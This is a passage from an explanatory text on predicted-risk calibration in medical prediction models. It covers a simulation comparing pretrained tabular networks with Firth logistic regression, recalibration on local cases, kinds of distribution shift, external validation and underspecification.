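- Asymmetric: the risk came from a weighted sum, but through a curve that approaches 100% faster than it approaches 0%.

Ebrahim combined the four patterns with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and training tables of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 rows, which gave 48 main scenarios. He added ten more to test features such as extra columns of noise. He simulated each scenario 150 to 200 times for the pretrained models and 500 times for the other methods. The pretrained models were TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, all with default settings. The reference method was FLIC, the version of Firth's logistic regression with a corrected constant. The remaining methods were ordinary and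 ridge logistic regression, a generalised additive model and the boosting method LightGBM.

The main measure was the true integrated calibration index, or true ICI:

ICI = (1/N) Σ |p̂ − c(p̂)|

Here N is the number of test patients, p̂ a patient's predicted risk, and c(p̂) the average true risk of patients with that prediction, read from a smooth curve. If patients given a risk of 20% have an average true risk of 16%, each adds 0.04 to the sum. A true ICI of 0.01 means the predictions are off by one percentage point on average. The index can miss errors for individuals. If half of the patients given 20% have a true risk of 10% and the other half 30%, the errors cancel.

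Ebrahim called a pretrained model better than FLIC only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in true ICI was beyond a margin of 0.01 (0.003 at the 3% event rate) in the model's favor. He called the two equivalent if the whole interval was within the margin in both directions, and the result inconclusive if the interval crossed the margin. For the calibration slope, the margin was a factor of 1.1.

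These margins are wide. At 3,000 rows and a 10% event rate, FLIC's error was only 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, so even a perfect model could not have beaten it by a full point. Ebrahim tested this by including the true risks as a "model", and in 12 of the 48 main scenarios they counted only as equivalent to FLIC. "Equivalent" therefore means only that any difference was small in absolute terms, and one method may still have been better.

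### Results with eight features

The table shows how often each pretrained model was better or worse than FLIC on true ICI in the 48 main scenarios.

| Model | Better | Equivalent | Inconclusive | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitra-v2 | 2 | 44 | 2 | 0 |

Every "better" result came from tables with 200 rows and a 3% event rate, or about six events each. On these tables, TabPFN-3.5's average error was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower than FLIC's, a large gain when the average risk is only 3%. In the linear pattern, FLIC's error was 1.9 percentage points.

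The calibration slopes differed more. With 200 rows and a 10% event rate, as in the invented pneumonia table, FLIC's median slope was 0.72 to 0.75, which is about what Riley's formula predicts. TabICLv2's was 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5's was 1.02 to 1.19, so its predictions were not quite extreme enough.

A wrong calibration slope distorts high predicted risks much more than low ones. Most patients have low predicted risks, so an average over all patients can hide a clear difference in slope. The difference matters more to a doctor who uses the model to find the few patients at high risk.

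At 200 rows and a 10% event rate, all the slope estimates favoured the pretrained models, but the results varied so much from table to table that some of the intervals crossed the margin. Ebrahim called those comparisons inconclusive and did not count the pretrained models' slopes as better.

### Why 3,000 rows were often not enough

Ebrahim also counted how often each method produced a model that was well calibrated by three measures. The average predicted risk had to be within one percentage point of the true average at event rates of 10% and 30%, and within 0.3 points at 3%. The calibration intercept had to be within 0.1 of zero, and the slope had to be between 0.9 and 1.1. The table gives the share of 3,000-row training tables that produced a model meeting all three conditions, with ranges across the four patterns.

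| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

At event rates of 3% and 10%, no method met the conditions in at least 80% of tables at any size up to 3,000 rows. At an event rate of 30%, a few methods just reached 80% in some patterns, and TabPFN-3.5 was the only pretrained model among them.

Some of these failures occur with logistic regression on data that match its assumptions exactly, so sampling error must cause much of the problem. If the true event rate is 10%, a sample of 3,000 patients will have an event rate below 9% or above 11% about 7% of the time, and a model trained on such a sample will get the average risk wrong by about as much. The calibration slope also varies between samples. Its standard deviation is about 0.06 at this sample size and an AUC of 0.80, according to an approximation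 in Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*. Even if the slope were perfect on average, it would then fall outside 0.9 to 1.1 for about one sample in ten.

Pavlou and colleagues also simulated tables just large enough for a median slope of 0.9, the usual target, with a 10% event rate and an AUC of 0.70. With 12 features, 73% of the models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15, but with four features only 54% did. Models with fewer features need fewer rows to reach the same median slope, and slopes vary more when there are fewer rows. With four features, the tables had to be 2.7 times as large to raise the share to 80%. With 18 or more features, they were already large enough.

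### The effect of a default setting

TabICLv2 did worst on the larger tables, apparently because of a setting called the softmax temperature. The network divides its score for each outcome by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. The default is 0.9, which multiplies the predicted log-odds by 1/0.9, or 1.11, so a risk of 10% becomes 8.0% and one of 3% becomes 2.1%.

Other errors hide this distortion on small tables, but they shrink as the table grows, while the distortion remains. At a 10% event rate, TabICLv2's average error was still 1.3 percentage points at 3,000 rows, compared with about 0.7 for TabPFN-3.5, whose default temperature is 1. The distortion also makes predictions too low on average when events are rare. At a 3% event rate and 3,000 rows, TabICLv2's average predicted risk was about 2.3% to 2.4%.

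Ebrahim tested this explanation by changing the temperature to 1 in the scenarios with a 10% event rate. At 3,000 rows, TabICLv2's slope moved close to 1, and the share of tables that met all three conditions rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. Changing TabPFN-3.5's temperature to 0.9 increased its error. The temperature setting may also partly explain why TabICLv2 underestimated default rates on 13 of the 14 credit datasets described earlier, where it also ran with its default settings.

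### Random designs

All 48 main scenarios had eight features, so a conclusion could depend on that choice. Ebrahim drew another 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 features, 150 to 4,000 rows, event rates of 2% to 40% and true AUCs of 0.65 to 0.90. Each design produced only one training table, so he fitted a model to the differences between the methods to separate the trend from the noise.

In this analysis, TabICLv2's average error was more than one percentage point lower than FLIC's in 25% of the designs. The share was 38% for Mitra-v2, with TabPFN-3.5 in between. None of these pretrained models had an average error more than a point higher than FLIC's in any design. The gains were mostly on small tables with many features. Mitra-v2's share is probably too high, because it covers only the 828 designs that fit into graphics memory, and the excluded designs were the large ones.

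The random designs therefore favour the pretrained models more than the main scenarios do. The main reason is probably the number of features. With 200 rows, a 10% event rate and 30 features, there is less than one event per feature. If the features together are as predictive as in the pneumonia example, Riley's formula gives a slope of about 0.43 for ordinary logistic regression, compared with 0.73 for eight features. Firth's correction shrinks the weights only slightly, so FLIC has little protection against overfitting. A well-chosen heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap, but Ebrahim's main comparison was with FLIC.

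The analysis of the random designs also had a weakness, because it assumed that extra rows change a pretrained model's lead by the same amount whether a table has 4 features or 30. But a lead that exists mainly on small tables with many features should shrink quickly as those tables gain rows, and extra rows should matter less on other tables. The analysis predicted larger leads at 200 rows and eight features than the main scenarios had shown, and small losses at 3,000 rows where they had shown none. Its predictions agreed with only 12 to 15 of the 48 main scenarios. Allowing the effect of rows to depend on the number of features raised this to 26 to 29. This change came after Ebrahim had seen the results, and many disagreements remained.

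The main scenarios are the better guide for a table with eight features, but they may favor FLIC because their features are so regular. Ebrahim also assigned invented risks to real patients from three medical datasets, keeping their actual features. FLIC's median slope was below 1 at every table size in every dataset, ranging from 0.40 to 0.97, while TabPFN-3.5's stayed between 0.97 and 1.08. In a dataset of bleeding trauma patients, FLIC's slope was still only 0.81 to 0.83 at 3,000 rows.

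### Other comparisons of calibration

Studies that use real outcomes have generally found good calibration in pretrained models, but few compare them with a carefully fitted logistic regression. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 pretrained models on 160 classification datasets with at most 5,000 training rows. Ten of them had a better average rank on expected calibration error than all the conventional methods, which were XGBoost, a neural network and a Bayesian method based on trees. The comparison did not include logistic regression. Among the pretrained models, LimiX-2 ranked first for accuracy, TabPFN-3.5 for the Brier score and Causilo for one of the two versions of the expected calibration error.

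Zhao and colleagues also looked for dataset properties associated with poor calibration. Overlap between the classes, measured by how often similar cases had different outcomes, had the strongest association, with a correlation of 0.64 with calibration error. Medical and credit data usually have a lot of overlap, since patients with similar records often have different outcomes. Models trained on larger tables tended to have lower calibration error, but table size had little connection with accuracy.

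In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied TabPFN-2.5 to numerical summaries of images, texts and sound recordings. It had the best average rank for expected calibration error among nine methods, including logistic regression. These summaries contain strong signals and the classes are often easy to separate, so the result may not carry over to hospital records.

De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, reached a less favourable conclusion on 112 datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They used conformal prediction, which turns predicted probabilities into a set of plausible outcomes for each case, chosen so that about 90% of the sets overall contain the true outcome. A larger set means a less certain prediction. They calculated how often sets of each size contained the true outcome and recorded the lowest rate. It averaged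 0.49 to 0.52 for the pretrained models, 0.53 to 0.54 for boosting and 0.58 for logistic regression, although the pretrained models had the highest AUCs.

This measure differs from calibration error because it tests sets built from the probabilities, and a group with few cases can determine the score. A simple nearest-neighbour method scored best, at 0.64, despite having the lowest AUC. The gap was much larger on 20 very noisy simulated datasets with poorly separated classes, where the pretrained models scored 0.61 and boosting scored 0.84. That is a reason to check the pretrained models' most confident predictions separately when the data are noisy.

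### Recalibrating on local cases

Recalibration corrects a finished model's predictions using cases from the place where people will use it. The simplest version adds a constant to every patient's log-odds, which raises or lowers all the risks. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The analyst estimates the intercept a and slope b by fitting a logistic regression to the local cases. If b is positive, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases, where each step is the observed event rate among patients with similar predictions.

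In Van Calster and colleagues' example, a heart-disease model developed at 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, greatly overestimated risk in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the actual odds were about a third of the predicted odds. The slope was also poor, at 0.63, so correcting the intercept alone would not have been enough. Similarly, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that, in a New York hospital system, refitting both the intercept and the slope worked better than changing the intercept alone.

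#### How many local cases it takes

Ebrahim recalibrated FLIC and the pretrained models on 100 or 500 new patients from the same simulated population. With 500 patients, logistic recalibration helped a lot where the original model was poor. In the linear pattern with 200 training rows and a 3% event rate, it reduced FLIC's average error from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points. After this step, the pretrained models were equivalent to FLIC in nearly every scenario. An analyst who can get 500 more patients from the same population could instead add them to the training data, but the simulation did not test this.

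Recalibrating on 100 patients made the predicted probabilities less accurate for models trained on 500 rows. TabPFN-3.5's error rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points in the linear pattern with a 10% event rate. This happened because a and b are themselves estimated from those patients. At that event rate, 100 patients include about ten events, and the standard error of the constant alone is roughly 0.33 on the log-odds scale. An error of that size turns a risk of 10% into 7% or 13%. With 500 patients, the standard error is about 0.15, and the risk becomes 9% or 11%.

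Recalibration replaces the model's error in level and slope with the sampling error of the local cases, so it helps only if the model's error is larger. For models trained on 3,000 rows from the same population, even 500 local patients were too few, and logistic recalibration increased the average error of FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Isotonic regression was the worst form of recalibration with both 100 and 500 patients. It estimates a separate event rate for each step of the staircase, so it divides a few events among many groups. If nobody in the lowest group has the event, it gives future patients in that group a risk of exactly zero. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) notes that such zeros can make the logarithmic loss infinite. In that study, a more flexible formula with a quadratic term outperformed simpler ones only when there were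 more calibration cases.

In nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, Berta and colleagues also found that smooth corrections, including variants of logistic recalibration, generally improved the Brier score more than staircase methods, which often made it worse. For conventional classifiers on tables, however, no method improved consistently on the uncorrected predictions. Isotonic regression, a staircase method, was nevertheless the best correction for four of the five classifiers in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), which predicted which customers would leave a telephone company. The researchers had given extra weight to the rarer outcome when training tree ensembles. This pushed the predictions towards two extremes, which a simple rescaling could not correct.

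A statistical test can help decide whether a model needs recalibration, but it often misses small errors. Ebrahim simulated test sets of at least 1,000 patients and applied the Cox test, which checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. It detected an average error of one percentage point only about 40% of the time, and an error of five points about 98% of the time. Ebrahim also tried a rule that recalibrated a model if the Cox test found a problem and then applied his own second test. When the second test still found a problem, the model was inadequate in about 87% of cases. When it found none, about half of the recalibrated models were still inadequate.

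#### When the event rate changes

Recalibration was most useful when the training and test patients came from different populations. Ebrahim trained the methods on data from real patients in four medical datasets and tested them on other groups. He calls this part exploratory because he had to depart from the registered plan. For example, he split one dataset by hospital because its dates were missing.

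When the event rate stayed similar, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were usually better calibrated than FLIC on small tables. For predicting death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's measured calibration error was 2.4 percentage points lower than FLIC's at 200 rows and almost the same at 3,000.

In two cases the event rate differed greatly between the training and test data. Among stroke patients, 80% of the British training group were dead or dependent on others after six months, compared with 55% of the test group, which came from other countries. Among hospital patients with sepsis, the death rate was 4.9% in the training group and 19% in the test group, whose patients met a stricter definition of the disease. Every method's predictions were far too high for the stroke patients and far too low for the sepsis patients. Adding training rows did not help, because they came from the same population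 as the first ones. TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 had slightly higher errors than FLIC in both cases.

Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients removed most of the error. For FLIC and the pretrained models, the average error fell from 20–22 percentage points to 1.4–2.3 for the stroke patients, and from 12–14 points to 2.5–3.3 for the sepsis patients. Recalibrating on 100 patients removed less. Many of the recalibrated models still showed some miscalibration on Ebrahim's test, as expected, since a new constant and slope cannot correct for a feature whose effect differs between the two populations.

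## How robustness to changed assumptions is tested

In Ebrahim's stroke and sepsis data, the event rate among the test patients differed greatly from the training rate, and every method's predictions were far off. A constant event rate is one of four assumptions behind any classifier that learns from past cases:

- New cases are the same kind of people as the training cases.
- The event is as common among them.
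- Staff measure and record the features in the same way.
- The features have the same relation to the outcome.

Pretrained networks also rely on these assumptions. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the training and test rows in each simulated pretraining table normally come from the same process. The network therefore learns to predict for cases like those in the table. TabPFN-3.5 is a partial exception, because some of its simulated tables have test rows from a different group than the training rows.

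### Kinds of shift

Statisticians treat a table as a sample from a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of features x and outcome y. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

In the invented pneumonia table, P(x) is the mix of patients and P(y|x) is the risk of death for a patient with given features. P(y) is the event rate, and P(x|y) is the mix of features among patients who died and among those who survived. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

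| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of patients | Risk for given features | A second hospital's patients are ten years older on average, but two patients with the same features have the same risk at either hospital. |
| Label shift | Event rate | Features of those who die and of those who survive | A researcher keeps all 20 deaths but only a random half of the 180 survivors, which raises the event rate from 10% to 18%. |
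| Concept shift | Risk for given features | Often the mix of patients | A new treatment halves the odds of death for diabetic patients only. |
| Subpopulation shift | Share of each group | Risk within each group | Care home residents go from a tenth of the patients to half. |

Subpopulation shift is usually a form of covariate shift, but it has its own name because an average can hide a group for which the model predicts poorly. Suppose a model's predicted risks are correct for everyone except care home residents, for whom they are eight percentage points too low. The average prediction is then 0.8 points too low if a tenth of the patients are residents, and four points too low if half are.

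A change in how a predictor is measured affects both the mix of recorded values and their relation to risk. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* lists different cut-offs for categories and tests from different manufacturers among the causes of such changes. A change of units is a cruder example. The invented table records urea in mmol/L, while American laboratories usually report urea nitrogen in mg/dL, so a sample recorded as 7 in the table would be reported as about 20. With a weight of 0.08 for urea, using the wrong unit adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the 70-year-old woman described earlier and raises her predicted risk from 5% to 13%.

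Covariate shift does not harm a model that predicts the right risk for every kind of patient. But a logistic regression that is linear in blood pressure and trained mostly on patients above 110 mmHg may fit those patients well and badly misjudge patients at 80 mmHg. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, therefore reject the idea that simpler models are less sensitive to shift. Their argument is weaker for small datasets, because a flexible model would also have almost no patients at 80 mmHg to learn from.

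Concept shift is harder to handle because the old data may contain little information about the new relation. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes it as common in tables because of missing variables and hidden confounders. For example, the invented table has no column for blood oxygen. If a second hospital treats patients with good oxygen levels at home, the patients it admits will have a higher risk at the same eight readings. Medical knowledge can also go out of date. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) found that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared.

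Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, note that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. Some shifts are harmless, but a statistical test that compares old and new features would still raise an alarm if, for example, the new patients were younger and the model predicted well for them. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor for pretrained networks to avoid such false alarms. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions for the new cases while staying accurate on old cases with known outcomes. If the network can do both easily, the new cases probably differ in a way that matters. Their proof that the monitor will detect a shift covers only severe shifts. No monitor that works without outcomes can detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution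 of features stays the same.

### Correcting for a changed event rate

Label shift has a simple correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds of death for a patient with features x are

P(death|x) / P(survival|x) = [P(x|death) / P(x|survival)] × [π / (1−π)]

where π is the event rate. Under label shift, the first bracket is the same in both populations, so only the second changes. Taking logarithms gives

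new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(new rate) − logit(old rate)

where logit(p) is the log-odds for a probability p. If the event rate rises from 10% to 20%, the correction adds 0.81 to everyone's log-odds. The woman's risk goes from 5% to 11%, and that of the sicker 80-year-old man from 27% to 45%. The ranking and the AUC stay the same.

The correction does not remove errors the model already had. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which sets out the same derivation, notes that an error in the log-odds stays the same size, while the error in probability may grow or shrink. If the model predicted a 5% risk for the woman at the old hospital and her true risk was 8%, the prediction was three points too low. After the correction, the model would predict 11% when her true risk was 16%, which is more than five points too low.

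Ebrahim's two cases allow a comparison with real data. The error measure is the calibration intercept, and its ranges span the medians for the different methods and table sizes.

| Data | Event rate, training | Event rate, test | Correction from the formula | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, death in hospital | 4.9% | 19% | −1.45 − (−2.97) = +1.52 | +1.2 to +1.5 |
| Stroke, death or dependency | 80% | 55% | 0.20 − 1.39 = −1.19 | −1.1 to −1.5 |

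The formula comes close in both cases. If the features had explained the change in event rate, the models would have predicted much of it and the measured errors would have been much smaller. The sepsis models were unlikely to do this, because their only features were age, sex and the number of the septic episode. The close match does not prove a pure label shift, since other kinds of shift can produce the same average error.

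The event rate rarely changes alone. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that hospitals with very different event rates may also differ in their mix of patients. Suppose a second hospital has a 20% death rate only because its patients are older and sicker. The model already gives such patients higher risks, so 27% is still right for the man. The formula would wrongly raise his risk to 45% because it would count his age and illness twice.

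*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses the simplest kind of recalibration, a constant fitted to local cases. This avoids the double counting because the constant adds only what the features have not explained. But the local outcomes have to be known, which can take years if the event is death within two years, and a constant estimated from few events is unreliable, as in Ebrahim's recalibration on 100 patients.

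Adjusting a model's predictions by a constant cannot correct for a change in the relation between patients' features and their outcomes. For example, a second hospital might admit the same mix of 1,000 patients but have no intensive care beds, so that more of those with low blood pressure die.

| Patients | Risk at the first hospital | Risk at the second | Prediction after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
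| 500 with low blood pressure | 15% | 35% | 28% |
| 500 others | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| All | 10% | 20% | 19.5% |

The average predicted risk is now almost right, but the predictions for both groups are wrong. The uncorrected model was exactly right for the 500 others, and the correction doubled their predicted risk. The ratio P(x|death)/P(x|survival) has changed in this hospital, so each patient would need a different correction.

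Lyu and colleagues estimate such corrections by keeping the old model and adding a second weighted sum of the features to its log-odds. They fit the second sum to new cases with a lasso penalty, so most of its weights are zero and the nonzero ones correspond to features whose effects have changed. This works best if only a few effects have changed and there are enough new events to find them.

### Holding out a hospital, a region or a period

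A random split tests a model on cases from the same pool as its training data, so it is a suitable test only if future cases will come from that pool too. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 datasets, gives payment fraud as an example. A random split works for a model that searches last year's payments for fraud. But a model that blocks fraudulent payments as they happen needs to be trained on earlier payments and tested on later ones, because a random split would let it learn from payments made after those it is tested on. A model meant for new hospitals needs a grouped split, which puts all of a hospital's patients in either the training set or the test set.

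In medical research, temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same place, and geographic validation tests it on patients from another place. Both are forms of external validation. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classes temporal validation as weak. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises against splitting a dataset by date when building a model, because training on the older patients may produce an outdated model, while training on the newer ones leaves only historical patients for the test.

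Leaving out one region at a time wastes less data. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* describes refitting 16 models seven times, each time without one region, and testing them on that region's residents. The researchers also refitted the models without the last 28 days of data and tested them on that period. This test was less independent than the regional one because survivors from the earlier period appeared in both the training and the test data, although with updated features.

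Testing a model on a held-out hospital exposes it to every real difference between two places, including ones nobody thought of. The result cannot show which assumption failed, and it is weak evidence about a third hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* therefore argues that one good external result does not make a model valid, and that researchers should test it in many places and over time. Dockès and colleagues recommend calculating the score separately for each site and reporting the worst one. They also warn that separately collected datasets can share a bias. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, a model can pass every external test and still fail on them.

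### TableShift

Comparing learning methods requires many shifts between training and test data, all tested in the same way. TableShift provides 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy, each with at least 1,000 cases. Each task divides the cases by one variable, such as region or income, and keeps some groups out of training. The diabetes task trains on white non-Hispanic Americans and tests on everyone else. The public health insurance task trains on people without disabilities and tests on people with them, which imitates a survey that failed to reach disabled people.

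Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including boosting, neural networks and methods designed to resist distribution shift. They chose each method's settings from 100 trials using only familiar groups, then tested the method on new cases from both familiar and held-out groups. This imitates the situation of an analyst who knows nothing about the population where the model will be used.

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned methods lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy when the population changed, so their benchmark cannot show how often such a change reduces accuracy. They also left out logistic regression, so evidence on its performance has to come from other studies.

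### The shift gap

The shift gap is a model's performance on new cases that resemble the training data minus its performance on shifted cases. Gardner and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their gaps are negative. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) measures performance by AUC and reports positive gaps.

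A model with a small gap can still predict poorly. A model whose AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.76 has a gap of 0.06, and one whose AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.69 has a gap of 0.01, but the first has the higher AUC both before and after the shift. A model that gives everyone the same risk has no gap. In TableShift, the methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap by doing worse on familiar groups. Among the nine pretrained models that Loza and colleagues compared, those with the best AUCs on shifted data did not have the smallest gaps.

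The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Under a pure label shift the AUC does not change, so a model can have a gap of zero even if all its probabilities are wrong. Accuracy can change even for a rule that has learned nothing. A rule that predicts survival for everyone is right 90% of the time at a 10% death rate and 80% of the time at a 20% rate, a gap of ten points.

Even a model that predicts every patient's risk correctly can have a large gap in AUC between two hospitals. Suppose half of the first hospital's patients have a 2% risk of death and half have an 18% risk. The model's AUC there is 0.72. At a second hospital, where 90% of the patients have the 18% risk, its AUC is 0.55, because most pairs of patients have equal risks. A fairer comparison keeps the test population fixed and changes the training population. Dockès and colleagues did this with records from the UK Biobank,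 a large health study, by training models on younger or older participants and testing them on the same age group.

### Shifts that researchers create

An analyst without data from a second hospital can search for a difficult split of the data they have. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* presents a search for the split whose training and test rows differ most on chosen summaries of the data, such as how much information the features carry about the outcome. It also presents a way to generate artificial tables whose summaries match those of a target population. Searched splits often made a more realistic test than random ones, but some failed to predict performance on the real target. On a table with 20 deaths, a search through thousands of splits could also put the most unusual deaths in the test set by chance, which would make any model look fragile.

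Simulation gives researchers the most control. They can generate outcomes from one set of weights, train a model, change a single weight, and measure how much further the model's predictions fall from the true risks. The result depends on how realistic the simulated patients and the chosen change are.

Using real patients with simulated outcomes solves half of this problem. Ebrahim fitted a logistic regression to the real outcomes in three medical datasets, then added a U-shaped effect of one feature and an interaction. For stroke patients, the U-shaped effect was of blood pressure, and the interaction was an extra effect of age in patients with impaired consciousness. He set the average risk to 10% or 30%, drew new outcomes, and trained and tested the methods on different groups of patients. The feature differences between the groups were therefore real, but the relation between features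 and outcome was known and constant, so this tests covariate shift alone. The true risks still follow an equation that Ebrahim chose, which adds only two terms to a logistic regression.

Researchers can also alter the inputs of a trained model by adding noise, changing units or deleting a column. In a logistic regression, part of the effect can be calculated from the weights. If a faulty blood pressure cuff reads 10 mmHg too low and the weight is −0.02, every patient's log-odds rise by 0.2, and subtracting 0.2 from the intercept corrects the error. In a forest, the same fault changes the prediction only for patients near a cut-off, so the analyst has to run the altered table through the model. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* recommends estimating the effect of a known measurement difference before a model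 goes into use.

Gardner (2024), in *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, tested how models handle missing columns by removing features from the test data step by step, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. Such tests show how a model depends on its inputs, but not whether the relation between features and outcome will hold elsewhere. Some altered rows may also describe patients who could not exist.

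### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Sometimes a model fails in use because relying on the wrong pattern improves its predictions on the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer diagnosis model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Any method that predicts well on such data will use the marks.

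D'Amour and colleagues studied a different failure, which they call underspecification. A learning procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Which model it returns can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as a neural network's random starting weights. Other researchers call such a collection of nearly equivalent models a Rashomon set.

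Suppose that in the pneumonia table most care home residents are about 85 and most other patients about 75. Model 1 gives age a weight of 0.08 per year and does not include care home residence. Model 2 gives age a weight of 0.02 per year and care home residence a weight of 0.6. Both models put a typical resident 0.8 above a typical other patient on the log-odds scale, with a risk of 16% for the resident and 8% for the other patient. Twenty deaths would rarely be enough to show which model is right. If the hospital then starts to admit 45-year-olds from a home for disabled adults, model 1 gives them a risk of 0.8% and model 2 gives them 8%.

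Researchers can detect this by training several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice and running stress tests on all of them. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types:

- Stratified tests compare performance across groups within one dataset, such as care home residents and others. Gardner's dissertation uses a related measure, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.
- Shifted tests measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way.
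- Contrastive tests change one input of a single case, such as the care home entry, and check whether the prediction changes as it should.

If the models' ordinary scores agree but their stress test results vary widely, the problem is underspecified. If all the models get worse by the same amount, the cause is more likely a real difference between the two populations. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood has no random starting point, so repeating the fit gives the same weights. An analyst can instead refit it on bootstrap samples, which would probably produce models resembling both model 1 and model 2.

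### Why small tables make testing harder

Suppose the 200 patients of the invented table came from four hospitals, with 50 patients and five deaths at each. An analyst trains a model on three hospitals and tests it on the fourth. If the AUC at the fourth is 0.80, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 1. The AUC for the other three hospitals has a standard error of 0.07. The standard error of the shift gap is therefore about 0.14, and the gap would have to be about 0.28 or more to be statistically significant. Holding out a hospital also leaves only 15 deaths for training, so the model would probably be worse than one trained on the whole table even if the hospitals were identical.

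Published guidance recommends far more data for external validation. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion to use more than 250 events and 250 non-events to detect small but important errors. At a 10% event rate, 100 events would require about 1,000 patients, five times as many as in the invented table.

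Calibration is especially difficult to check in a small sample, because even correct risks can look wrong. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 validations of a model with correct risks, each with 100 people and about 43 events, and the calibration curves scattered around the ideal line.

Studies of methods in general can avoid this problem by making the training table small and keeping the test set large. From each of the four real datasets, Ebrahim drew 100 training tables at each size, starting at 200 rows, and tested every model on the whole external group. The results show how a method trained on 200 rows usually behaves under a given shift, but a doctor who has only 200 rows cannot use them to determine whether the model from that particular table will still perform well at another hospital.

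## How simple and flexible models perform when conditions change

For cases unlike any in the training data, logistic regression extends its straight line indefinitely, while a tree repeats the prediction of its outermost group.

### Beyond the training range

Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression and a decision tree on patients aged 40 to 70, and an 85-year-old arrives. With a weight of 0.05 per year of age, logistic regression gives this patient log-odds 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 higher than an otherwise identical 70-year-old. If its predicted risk of death is 5% for the 70-year-old, it is 10% for the 85-year-old. The tree has no cut-off above 70, so it puts both patients in the same final group. If it predicts 5% for the 70-year-old, it also predicts 5% for the 85-year-old. Forests and boosted trees behave the same way because they are made of such trees.

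For age, logistic regression's straight line is a better guess than a tree's constant prediction, since the risk of death keeps rising with age. For other features, the line can be much worse. Suppose the training patients had blood pressures between 90 and 130 mmHg, and the fitted weight is −0.02 per mmHg because low pressure was the danger among them. For a new patient with a pressure of 200, logistic regression predicts log-odds 1.4 lower than for an otherwise identical patient at 130. This turns a risk of 5% into 1.3%, although a pressure of 200 is dangerous. A tree would leave the risk at 5%.

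Adding curved terms to a logistic regression can make this problem worse. The squared blood pressure term described earlier adds 0.88 to the log-odds at 170 mmHg but 3.22 at 200, which is enough to raise a 5% risk above 50%. Many statisticians therefore use splines that become straight lines outside the range of the data.

In McCarter's toy test with one feature and two training cases, the predictions of TabPFN, a pretrained network, gradually became less certain beyond the outermost cases. It is unclear whether the same happens on a real table with eight features.

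### Gaps inside the training range

A new patient can also be unlike those in the training data even when every feature is within its usual range. For example, the training data may contain no younger patients with low blood pressure.

| Patients | Risk in the training data |
|---|---|
| Over 60, normal blood pressure | 10% |
| Over 60, low blood pressure | 25% |
| Under 60, normal blood pressure | 3% |
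| Under 60, low blood pressure | no patients |

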